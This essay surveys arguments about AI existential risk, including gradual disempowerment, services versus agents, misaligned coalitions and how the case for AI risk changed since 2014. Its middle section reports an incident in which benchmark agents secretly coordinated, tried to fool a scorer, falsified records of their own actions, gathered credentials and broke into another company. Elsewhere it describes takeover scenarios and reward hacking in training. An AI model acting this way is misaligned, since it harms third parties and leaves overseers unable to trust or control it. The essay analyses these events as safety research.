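People could lose their influence over decades without any single event to resist, such as the start of a war. Dafoe thought value erosion might end this way, as competition helps countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values to spread. Only the case of autonomous AIs would require AI to have goals of its own.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI might bring this about. In the first, machine learning makes us much better at getting what we can measure, but not correspondingly better at getting what we want. For example, a school authority might tell its AI to raise exam results. The AI works out what examiners reward and drills pupils in it, so results improve while the pupils learn less. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives an example from academia, where researchers could raise their citation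 counts by publishing papers with errors, because other people would write replies that cite those papers.

Obedient AI could cause this sort of failure, since the school's system is doing what the authority asked. In the other route to failure, Christiano thinks that training, like a competitive economy, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence and may come to dominate a system until it suddenly breaks down. An AI that behaved like this would have a goal of its own, so the assumption that humans direct every system rules this route out.

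*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the same forum, questions whether the problem with measurement is likely enough to be worth worrying about, though its author doesn't claim any of the objections is decisive. One reason for doubt is that parents and employers would eventually notice that pupils with excellent results couldn't write a letter. The authority could then change the target, and an obedient AI would pursue the new one. The damage would last only if people had no better measure, or if those who benefited from the old one could prevent the change.

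Andrew Critch, who had written with Krueger on prepotent AI, shifted attention from particular systems to the processes they take part in. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine being the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. His examples include wars and economies. Persuading one company not to dig a mine achieves little, because another company will dig it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test identifies this kind of situation.

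In one version, companies automate completely and trade with each other because automated partners are faster. Eventually they form a "production web" that supplies all its own needs and doesn't need human workers or customers. Competitive pressure keeps it growing, and its side effects make the Earth uninhabitable for people.

One reader accepted that a company whose AI really served its shareholders would also automate and join the web, but asked at what point it would use its resources against their interests. Shareholders need air and food like everyone else. If their AI is obedient, they can tell it to stop polluting, or to press for a law that stops everyone.

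The answer must be that each company's shareholders gain from its own pollution and suffer from everybody's. A company that cleaned up alone would lose business and hardly improve the air. This is the race game with more players, and obedient AI doesn't remove the problem. But for Critch's story to happen, the players would have to leave the problem unsolved until it killed them, even with extremely capable advisers available. Human societies have often been slow to control pollution, but the people in charge have rarely had so clear a personal interest in controlling it.

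### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people might lose influence. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. Workers earn wages and spend them, so companies make things that workers want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictatorship needs people to run its security services.

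If AI does the work people do now, companies and governments no longer need their labour. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so. Wages fall, people have less to spend, and businesses pay more attention to whoever still has money. The government then gets most of its revenue from AI companies, so it loses little by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which have often been less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Elections may continue, but people can no longer back up their votes by withdrawing their labour.

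Ideologies that ruined their followers' communities have tended to die out, because they needed living people to spread them. If AI systems write most of what people read and increasingly communicate with each other, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one part of society for protection from the others only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, citizens who lived on the payments would depend heavily on the state without having any economic power over it. People without wages would still be better off with redistribution, but their payments would be only as secure as the political system that provided them.

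Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but matter less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households spend 70 of them. AI makes the economy ten times as large, and household spending doubles to 140, so the household share falls from 70 per cent to 14 per cent. Households can buy far more of anything that AI makes cheap, but nobody can make more land. If land prices rise in line with the whole economy, land costs ten times as much, and a household that doubles its spending on land can afford only a fifth as much as before.

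None of this requires misaligned systems. Kulveit and colleagues say that society could drift away from human interests while each AI follows the instructions it is given. But obedience alone doesn't seem enough to produce some of their more extreme outcomes, such as AI systems that effectively own themselves, or an economy devoted to vast calculations that no human understands or wants. Human-directed AI wouldn't buy computers for its own purposes, so somebody must be giving the orders that use up the other 86 per cent of the economy.

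The people giving those orders would have gained the influence that everyone else lost. The effects would resemble those of a deliberate seizure of power, though nobody need have planned it. The owners themselves might also have less freedom than they seem to. An owner who kept human staff out of kindness would lose customers to one who didn't, and a government that limited AI in its army might fall behind its neighbours. Owners and governments could still choose how to use their wealth, but only in ways that kept them competitive.

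Estimates of the danger vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He thought most of this risk fell between 2030 and 2040. His figure also covers AI that isn't under human direction, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from obedient systems alone.

### How smaller harms might add up

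The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that existential risk from AI may be accumulative, rather than coming from a decisive event such as a sudden takeover. In her account, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario as manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

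*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces such a path in more detail, from capable AI to widespread use, then to the loss of human jobs, and finally to people who can't afford what they need to survive. A guaranteed income would prevent the last step, and much of the paper's proposed remedy is aimed at that step.

Bales, who also co-wrote the *Philosophy Compass* survey, offers a similar model that he calls a polycrisis. He assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals, so his model starts from something close to human-directed AI. On this model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will make each other much worse, and the result will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

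The harms make each other worse mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, and disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong. Repeated cyberattacks use up money and expertise, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Wealthy people are best able to act, but they may have the least reason to because they can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities.

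Suppose a crisis causes 10 units of damage when a country's government can respond at full strength, 15 at two-thirds strength and 30 at one-third. Three crises that each met a full-strength response would cause 30 units in total. If each crisis instead used up a third of the government's original capacity and the next arrived before it recovered, the total would be 55 (10, 15 and 30). But if the government recovered fully between crises and the first led to rules that halved the damage from the other two, the total would be 20. Bales recognises that a dramatic accident could lead to better regulation, but he sets such cases aside because he wants to explore how things might go badly. His model therefore shows how harms could multiply but does not establish whether they will.

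Damage of 55 units is also far short of an existential catastrophe. Bales suggests three routes from one to the other: extreme concentration of power, a general handover of decisions to AI, and a takeover by power-seeking AI that a weakened society can't resist. Only the takeover requires AI with independent goals, although a handover that went far enough would raise the question of whether people were still directing anything.

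### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička mainly objects that the people in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues hardly fight back. Both describe feedback that worsens the danger but overlook feedback that would slow it. History suggests that people resist when machines threaten their livelihoods. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

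He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger traditions of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy. Permanent disempowerment of humanity would have to happen despite these differences.

This is a fair criticism of any scenario that treats people as spectators, but the historical cases are less encouraging than they look. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove this kind of power. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while the people resisting are still needed, but the danger is also hardest to see then. Jedlička also doesn't expect resistance to make the transition safe. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause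 severe social conflict before the technology arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer about differences between countries. A state that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind states that don't, until the most powerful economies belong to states whose citizens have the least influence. But a poorer country with nuclear weapons or strong allies might keep its way of life for a very long time.

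Some people expect institutions to adapt because they have adapted to every earlier technology. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that societies have survived inconsistent values and flawed governments because events moved slowly enough to leave a margin for error, and that AGI would remove this margin by speeding everything up. If so, past success is weak evidence that institutions will adapt to AGI. The argument depends on speed, so it is weaker if AI spreads through the economy over several decades.

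A more specific hope is that obedient AI would help people cooperate, by explaining to everyone where current trends were leading and negotiating on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such AI delegates, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. But better advice wouldn't be enough for the two racing companies, which already know that they would both do better by being careful. They need a way to check on each other and to punish a breach. AI could help with both, for instance by inspecting a rival's computers without revealing its secrets to a human. The rival would still have to agree to the inspection, and it would have reason to refuse if it expected to win.

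Another problem for ordinary citizens is that the companies and governments they would negotiate with may have better AI. An excellent AI lawyer helps a tenant, but it helps less if the landlord's is ten times as capable and the law favours landlords.

The scenarios are weakest in explaining why the loss would be permanent. Bales claims only that a bad situation could destroy humanity's long-term potential if it persisted. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that people might be unable to recover because they would have lost the usual means of putting things right, such as strikes, protests and the threat of revolt. This explains why most people couldn't reverse the change by themselves, but not why the people who still gave the orders would never reverse it.

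Operators might not want to restore everyone else's influence, because they benefit from its loss. The danger then is an entrenched elite, which would have to survive rivalries and changes of generation as a dictatorship would. Or operators might want to restore that influence but be trapped by competition, like a business owner who can't afford human staff. That trap lasts only as long as the competition does. If one competitor won outright, it could be generous without falling behind, and if there were only a few competitors, they might reach an agreement that billions of people could not. Neither outcome is certain to restore everyone else's influence, since the winner might be selfish and the agreement might protect only those who signed it.

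## Whether transformative AI would stay human-directed

Dictators, competing companies and careless shareholders can use AI in the ways described so far only if it keeps pursuing goals that people give it. That could change if people stopped supervising AI closely enough to notice what goals it was pursuing, or if training gave it goals that nobody chose. Some writers think neither is likely on a large scale, because AI under human direction can do everything people want done.

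### Services instead of agents

In 2019 K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent with plans for the world. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a turbine blade, with limited time and computing power, and then stops. If there were a service for every task, including developing new services, people would have all the abilities of a general agent without building one.

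Drexler based this picture on how AI research already works. Researchers build a system for some purpose, test it and release it, and they can automate each step. AI could therefore speed up its own development enormously without any one system rewriting itself or having the goal of becoming more capable.

Suppose a railway company wants a new timetable. One AI service forecasts how many people will travel, a second proposes timetables, and a third checks the proposals for clashes. A manager then picks one of the proposals that pass. Her choice doesn't affect the service that wrote the timetables, because its task ended when it delivered them. The checking service is scored on the faults it finds, so hiding the other service's faults would lower its score. Drexler thought people could prevent collusion between such systems by making them different from each other and limiting what they could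 communicate.

Services can still combine into a system that plans, as in Carlsmith's example of a company that automates its chief executive with several models. But that company would be planning for what its designers wanted. The bigger weakness in Drexler's argument is that he mostly shows people could use services, not that they would. He didn't deny that they could also build general agents, and many people would if agents were cheaper or faster.

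### The case from ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with earlier inventions. They use "normal" to describe present systems, to predict the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat AI. Electricity and the internet are also normal in this sense, so AI could be normal and still transform society. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

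Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control partly because a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI what to do, monitoring it and checking the results. Similarly, when industrial machines took over much physical labour, many workers went on to operate and supervise them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which gives them time to learn how to control it. The control they describe doesn't require AI to have good values. A company can limit what a system is permitted to do, much as it restricts what a new employee can sign, and shut the system down if necessary.

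The reply *AI is not normal technology* objects that proponents of the normal-technology view move too quickly from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. Gradual effects help people keep control because they leave time for correction. But they reveal little about where a system's aims come from, and AI, unlike electricity, has to be trained. Recommending that people keep control is also no evidence that they will.

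The prediction depends on whether checking can keep up with what AI produces. If a company's AI does ten times as much work and the company hires no more supervisors, each supervisor must check ten times as much or let most of the work through unchecked. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, quotes an argument that people can stay in charge only if their capacity to verify AI's work grows along with its capabilities. Part of the argument is that people should invest in tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into signals an expert can read. Such tools may well work, but they cost money, and a company may find it cheaper to check less.

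### What operators gain by checking less

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen distinguishes tool AIs, which only give people information and leave every action to them, from agent AIs, which act for themselves. He argues that agents will usually be cheaper to use. He also expects them to be more intelligent and more efficient, because a system that acts can learn from the results and learn how to learn. In his view, tools would be safer, but their users would be outcompeted by people who used agents.

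Human approval of every action can make an AI system much slower. Suppose a task has 60 steps, and the system needs one minute for each. If a manager spends nine minutes approving each step, the task takes ten hours instead of one. Her checking may still be worthwhile while the system is unreliable. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, about 45 per cent of tasks contain an error, so she finds a faulty task for every 20 hours of checking. If the chance of error falls to 0.1 per cent, only about 6 per cent of tasks contain one, and she needs more than 150 hours to find each one, so her employer will probably move her to other work.

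This decision is reasonable if the remaining errors are small, but dangerous if some are rare and very large, because the company has learned from experience that checking finds almost nothing.

One objection to Gwern is that agents and tools will specialise. On this view, most of the intelligence in a system like GPT-3.5 came from training it to predict text, and developers then added a small amount of training to make it useful. That may be true, but the added training could still determine what the system does with its intelligence. A company that buys an AI worker also cares little where its ability came from, provided that it can finish a job without help.

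Competition could therefore undermine human direction in a few steps:

1. Companies that let AI work on longer tasks alone produce more for less money, and their rivals have to follow, as in the race between two developers.
2. People see less of what the AI does, because checking it would use up the time they had saved.
3. Developers train AI for these longer tasks by rewarding results, and sometimes reward a system that got its result in a way nobody wanted.
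4. If the system learns an unintended aim from this, fewer people are in a position to notice.

Suppose a company gives AI 10,000 tasks a year, and in ten of them the system pursues something its operators wouldn't endorse. A person who checks one of those ten tasks notices the problem nine times out of ten. If the company checks every task, it misses about one case a year. If it checks a random tenth of them, it misses about nine. Undetected misaligned behaviour rises about ninefold, even though the AI is no more misaligned.

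So a structural cause can bring back the risk that human direction was supposed to exclude. The argument shows that unintended aims would matter more if training produced them, not that training will produce them. A company could spend some of the money it saved on better monitoring, but it would have to do so before anything had gone wrong, while its rivals spent their savings on something else.

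### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI took many actions that nobody had requested or was monitoring. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It told each agent to break into a piece of software through one specific weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. It also told the agents that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

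Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to the public.

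Many of these agents had an impossible task, because the weakness they had to use didn't give access to the flag. Within hours, they found another way to work out the flag. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

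The agents divided the work. One passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. Others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained small successful tests of this.

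Wijk and colleagues' most important finding was that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since many already had their answers or were confident that no legitimate solution existed. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass. Cotra told Axios that the agents kept working together after they found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

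OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible, since Greenblatt's short summary (2026), which has the same title as the investigators' report, lists specific solutions among the agents' less common reasons for joining. OpenAI also accepts that many agents continued because of what they believed about the scorer.

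The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because nobody had asked it to attack a real company. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. But 533 agents had been using the message board for some hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in.

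### A bad task, a learned goal or a weak fence

The incident can look like the result of a badly specified task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task and no good way to give up will try increasingly strange things. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to finish, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so.

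This explains why the trouble started where it did, but not the form it took. The logistics system that ignored drivers' rest hours had no instruction about them, whereas these agents had an explicit rule about the permitted method, discussed it at length and looked for a way round it. Trying hard to finish one's own task also doesn't explain why some agents were willing to fail theirs for the sake of others.

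OpenAI's evidence about training makes a learned goal more plausible. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents cheated in increasingly complex ways, and training reinforced this. One agent that was supposed to recreate a software package instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during training. OpenAI believes this began when models that had learned to cooperate on shared tasks started cooperating on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

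Passing the test by any available means comes close to an independent goal, since OpenAI didn't endorse it and the same behaviour had appeared in other tasks since May. According to OpenAI, some agents also turned from their own tasks to collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale. The goal was still narrow, because the access and credentials were meant to help the group pass tests that people had set.

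Other evidence suggests that containment failed. OpenAI hadn't applied the protections it uses for its public products, and its monitors weren't running on these exercises. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant the sighting was.

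Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but weak containment doesn't explain why the agents were trying to get out. OpenAI regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

OpenAI presents one result as evidence about safeguards, but it is also evidence about goals. When OpenAI ran the exercises with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If the instructions caused most of this drop, the tendency depended heavily on the setting and wasn't a fixed aim that the models pursued everywhere.

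### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether the task or the training mattered more by changing one and keeping the other the same.

| Test | Result if the task was at fault | Result if training instilled the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model only exercises it can solve | It follows the rules | It cheats whenever that is easier |
| Let it report an impossible exercise without losing marks | It reports the problem and stops | It keeps looking for a way round |
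| Run a version from before training rewarded cheating | It breaks the rules about as often | It breaks them much less often |
| Give it unrelated work, such as bookkeeping | It does the work normally | It looks for similar shortcuts and for other agents |

Researchers could also tell the agents that nobody would check how they found the flag. Agents that cared only about their own score would submit it and stop. If they went on helping others, they would have some further aim, which would be more worrying because passing the test wouldn't satisfy it. To measure how much containment mattered, researchers could repeat these tests on computers with no physical connection to anything else and count the escape attempts. A model might behave differently if it recognised the test, so good results would be less informative than bad ones.

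For now, outsiders can't run most of these tests. OpenAI cut off access to the internal model after the incident, even for its own researchers, and the agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum post about the investigation, criticised both limits and the lack of experiments that removed one suspected cause at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol is still in use and could be used for some of the tests, but it made up only about a twentieth of the agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to examine what motives lay behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

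The evidence so far best fits a combination of causes. Training seems to have produced a tendency to cheat and to cooperate with other agents, impossible tasks triggered it, and missing safeguards let the resulting behavior reach another company. If so, replacing those tasks would make a repetition less likely, but the tendency would remain and another impossible task could trigger it.

Cotra is much more alarmed. She says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and gradually take over the company's work. Her estimate is a personal judgement, and she gives no measurements to support it. She also acknowledges that these agents weren't trying very hard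 to be sneaky. They falsified records meant for the scorer, and the investigators found only rare signs of attempts to deceive people. However, the same techniques could deceive people if a later model had a reason to use them that way.

The incident raises a problem for Drexler's view but doesn't refute it. He thought people could prevent collusion by using systems that differed and couldn't freely communicate. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and they found a way to communicate. His conditions may be the right ones, but OpenAI met neither, and the obvious choice for a company is to run many copies of the best model.

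The result is mixed for Narayanan and Kapoor. The controls they recommend would apparently have worked, but one of the companies best placed to use them hadn't. OpenAI said it reduced its safeguards to find out what its models could do, so the incident isn't direct evidence that competition causes companies to check less. It is better evidence of how expensive checking has become. The investigators used about $400,000 of AI processing to analyse roughly 1,300 records from a single week. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, which made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

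### Coalitions of people and AI

If it's this hard to tell where an AI system's aim came from, perhaps people should prepare for dangerous behaviour without waiting to find out. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that once AI systems are agents, a person misuses one by telling it to do something by itself, and from then on its behaviour will look much the same as if it had decided to do this on its own.

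Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to take power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking companies are examples. The humans or the AIs may be in charge, or nobody may know which, and he thinks we usually don't need to know.

Developers have to watch what AI systems do to catch misalignment and what users do with them to catch misuse, and they can use much the same tools for both. A system that has learned to behave well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave is hard to distinguish from one in which somebody planted a secret trigger. Hidden messages between two AIs and user requests worded to get past a model's safeguards also pose similar problems, because in both cases an input leads an AI to do something bad.

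Ngo also thinks the size of a coalition often matters more to governments than who leads it. Publishing powerful models is a mistake if terrorists are the main danger in biology, but it may help the defenders if the main danger is states, which will have such models anyway. He worries that people who fear small groups and people who fear large institutions will split into opposing political camps, and he hopes a shared term will keep them together.

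But whether a person or the AI system holds the aim still determines which remedies can work. Suppose an AI system at a bank has been moving money to a group that plans to overthrow the government. If a director ordered this, the police can arrest him, a prosecutor can offer him a deal, and the prospect of prison may deter the next director. Retraining the system would achieve little while he was free to train it back. If the system learned the aim by itself, arresting the director wouldn't change the system, and every other bank that uses the same model might have the same problem. The developer would have to withdraw or retrain all the copies. The law could punish the developer for negligence, but legal penalties wouldn't deter the model.

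Persuasion also works differently on AI agents than on people. A colleague might convince the director that the coup was wrong or bound to fail, and the director might call it off for good. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also fairly easy to persuade. One message removed an agent's doubts, and another stopped a plan to email the owner of some data. But persuading one agent doesn't change other copies of the model, and the next message may change that agent's mind back. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

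Ngo's term has gaps too. It requires someone to grab power illegitimately, so it doesn't cover workers and voters who lose influence because companies legally replace them. It also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. The agents took a lot of access that wasn't theirs, but they had no human partner, and the aim was to pass a test.

His proposal is most useful in the first hours of an emergency. The bank would freeze the accounts and disconnect the system whoever was behind the transfers, and could investigate motives later. It would need to finish that investigation before switching the system back on, because it would have to decide whether to replace the director, the model or both.

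## How the case for AI risk changed from 2014 to 2026

Ngo's proposal to put power-seeking people and power-seeking machines in one category would have seemed odd in 2014. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, brought the misalignment argument to a wide audience, and its central danger was a machine that turns against its makers. Within a few years, people who regarded AI as an existential risk were also giving reasons that did not involve disobedient machines.

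In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) tried to identify how the arguments had changed. He did the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He thought it wasn't always clear which argument had persuaded the people who wanted to prioritize AI.

### What the sudden jump explained

Adamczewski finds three features in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom traces the danger to the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, assumes that capability will jump suddenly instead of growing step by step (the discontinuity assumption), and concludes that the likely result is an existential catastrophe.

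Without the discontinuity assumption, it is hard to see how a single AI system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough to take over the world. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of the next. If capability doubles every year, its system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, which is unlikely to be enough to defeat everyone else. If capability doubles every week, the same six months make it about 67 million times as capable. (Strictly speaking, this is very fast growth and not a jump, but it would have the same effect.)

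A jump would also prevent people from solving alignment by trial and error, because the first serious failure could come from a system already too powerful to correct. It also makes a "treacherous turn" more plausible, meaning that an AI behaves well while weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. A researcher who summarised Adamczewski's essay pointed out that if progress were gradual, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail. The agents that falsified their records in the Hugging Face incident partly fit this prediction. Investigators could read what the agents had done, but only after the attack.

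### The same problem without the jump

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the discontinuity assumption but still saw misalignment as the source of the danger. They argued that if companies used AI throughout the economy before anyone solved the alignment problem, human values would eventually lose their influence over the future. In this version, the danger depends on how far AI systems in general are ahead of humans rather than on the best system's lead over the second best, so no single system has to defeat the others.

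The researcher who summarised the essay wasn't satisfied with the obvious objection that people would notice the misalignment early and fix it while the systems were still weak. They thought a fault that is easy to see can still be hard to repair, and that people may keep a faulty system because it is useful. A mild example of the second problem is Anthropic's release of the version of Mythos 5 that its employees found more usable, a choice it later called a mistake.

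Another commenter imagined accidents getting worse for decades while governments argued about them. Some countries might ban AGI research, and others might speed it up in the hope that smarter systems would help with alignment. The commenter was fairly confident that a 200-year transition would be slow enough, but less confident the shorter the transition.

Dropping the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities also made the conclusion less definite. Adamczewski thought that Christiano and Grace hadn't taken a position on whether the harm they described counted as existential.

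### Reasons that survive obedience

Other writers dropped alignment as well. Adamczewski discussed the risks that people will misuse AI, that it will make war between great powers more likely, and that competition will cause value erosion. These arguments don't depend much on a discontinuity. He found that the risks were rarely existential in scale, and that the arguments for them were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. The researcher's summary adds that it wasn't clear why they applied to AI in particular rather than to any important technology.

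In 2025, Davidson and colleagues set out step by step how AI might enable a coup, and Kulveit and colleagues did the same for gradual disempowerment, so the complaint that such scenarios lack detail is now out of date. The point about scale has held up better, because both accounts need further assumptions to explain why the loss of power would be permanent.

At a conference on beneficial AGI in 2019, Richard Ngo noticed how varied the arguments for AI safety were. He had thought of them as aspects of one idea, but in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* he separated six, and a person could believe any one of them while rejecting the others. Only some of the six require AI to have goals that nobody intended.

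| Argument | Main claim | Does it need unintended goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisers are dangerous | An AI that maximises an imperfect measure of what people want will seize control and resist correction | Yes |
| Target loading | Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, they couldn't make an AI that tries to do it | Yes |
| Prosaic alignment | AI built without new insights into intelligence comes to run the economy, and competition defeats anyone who slows down to align it | Yes |
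| Human safety | Nobody can safely hold absolute power for very long, even with a faithful AI | No |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | People use AI to make terrible weapons or secure a dictatorship, or trust it with huge projects without enough checks | No |
| Large impacts | AI will change the world so much that it is worth trying to influence how | Not in its weaker form |

The human safety argument is the least familiar of these. Ngo credits the writer Wei Dai with drawing attention to it. If an AI faithfully carried out the wishes of one kind and sensible person for a billion years, her values would probably change in ways she would have rejected at the start, and the AI would follow them. Having the AI follow a committee or a democracy instead might help for a while, but Ngo doubts that any known institution would be much safer over such long periods.

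The argument from large impacts has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that AGI will matter at least as much as the industrial revolution. This gives people a reason to work on AGI only if they can improve the long-term result, and it isn't obvious that anyone in 1780 could have done that for steam power. The stronger form is that humans will become the second most intelligent species on Earth, and the most intelligent one will control the future unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

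Ngo regarded the growing number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality, because people who keep a conclusion while changing their reasons for it may be defending something they already wanted to believe. But he also gave an analogy to nuclear weapons, which he credits to Beth Barnes. Before any had been built, people could have worried about deliberate use, accidental detonation, a larger chain reaction than expected, or political instability. A movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have been just as divided about its reasons, and its overall concern would still have been justified.

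### Dafoe's three perspectives

In a 2020 essay, Allan Dafoe attributes some of this disagreement to different expectations of what AI will be like. On the superintelligence perspective, the main challenge is an AI agent with vastly greater abilities than any human. On the ecology perspective, many different systems interact, some resembling agents and others resembling services or companies. This perspective covers Drexler's services and the economist Robin Hanson's scenario in which machine agents displace human workers without any one system taking over. On the general purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power, electricity or computers, and even ordinary systems could change how countries fight or who earns money.

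Dafoe says that the superintelligence perspective identifies a sufficient but not necessary condition for existential risk, namely a superintelligent agent with the wrong goals. In the same year, Critch and Krueger argued that AI doesn't have to be human-level, general or superintelligent to threaten humanity's existence.

Dafoe's argument is a useful correction to anyone who thinks that refuting Bostrom would prove AI safe, but it doesn't show that the other routes are likely. Dafoe quotes estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six from all causes and one in ten from unaligned AI. So in 2020, someone as prominent as Ord still thought misalignment was by far the largest single danger. Dafoe wanted people to study all three perspectives, including the first.

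Someone who expects a single superintelligence soon has good reason to concentrate on the few organisations likely to build it, and to help them do it safely. People who expect the danger to come from many systems and institutions also need to know about antitrust law, nuclear command and labour markets. Dafoe thought the total risk on this broader view might be about as high, but spread over many more scenarios.

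Kasirzadeh's view that existential risk from AI can accumulate is also compatible with the older view that it can come from sudden, enormous events. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) claims only that such events are not the sole source.

### Older versions of the newer arguments

Early work on AI risk already covered dangers other than misalignment. "The Future of Human Evolution", which Bostrom published ten years before *Superintelligence*, describes how competition could gradually eliminate every kind of being we care about.

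Bostrom imagined people who copy their minds onto computers. A copy that spends time on jokes, music or friendship earns less than one that works constantly, so the constant workers soon outnumber the others. Some copies replace parts of their minds with more efficient components bought from others, and eventually there may be nobody left who has any experiences. The economy keeps growing and may look extremely advanced from outside. Bostrom thought that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

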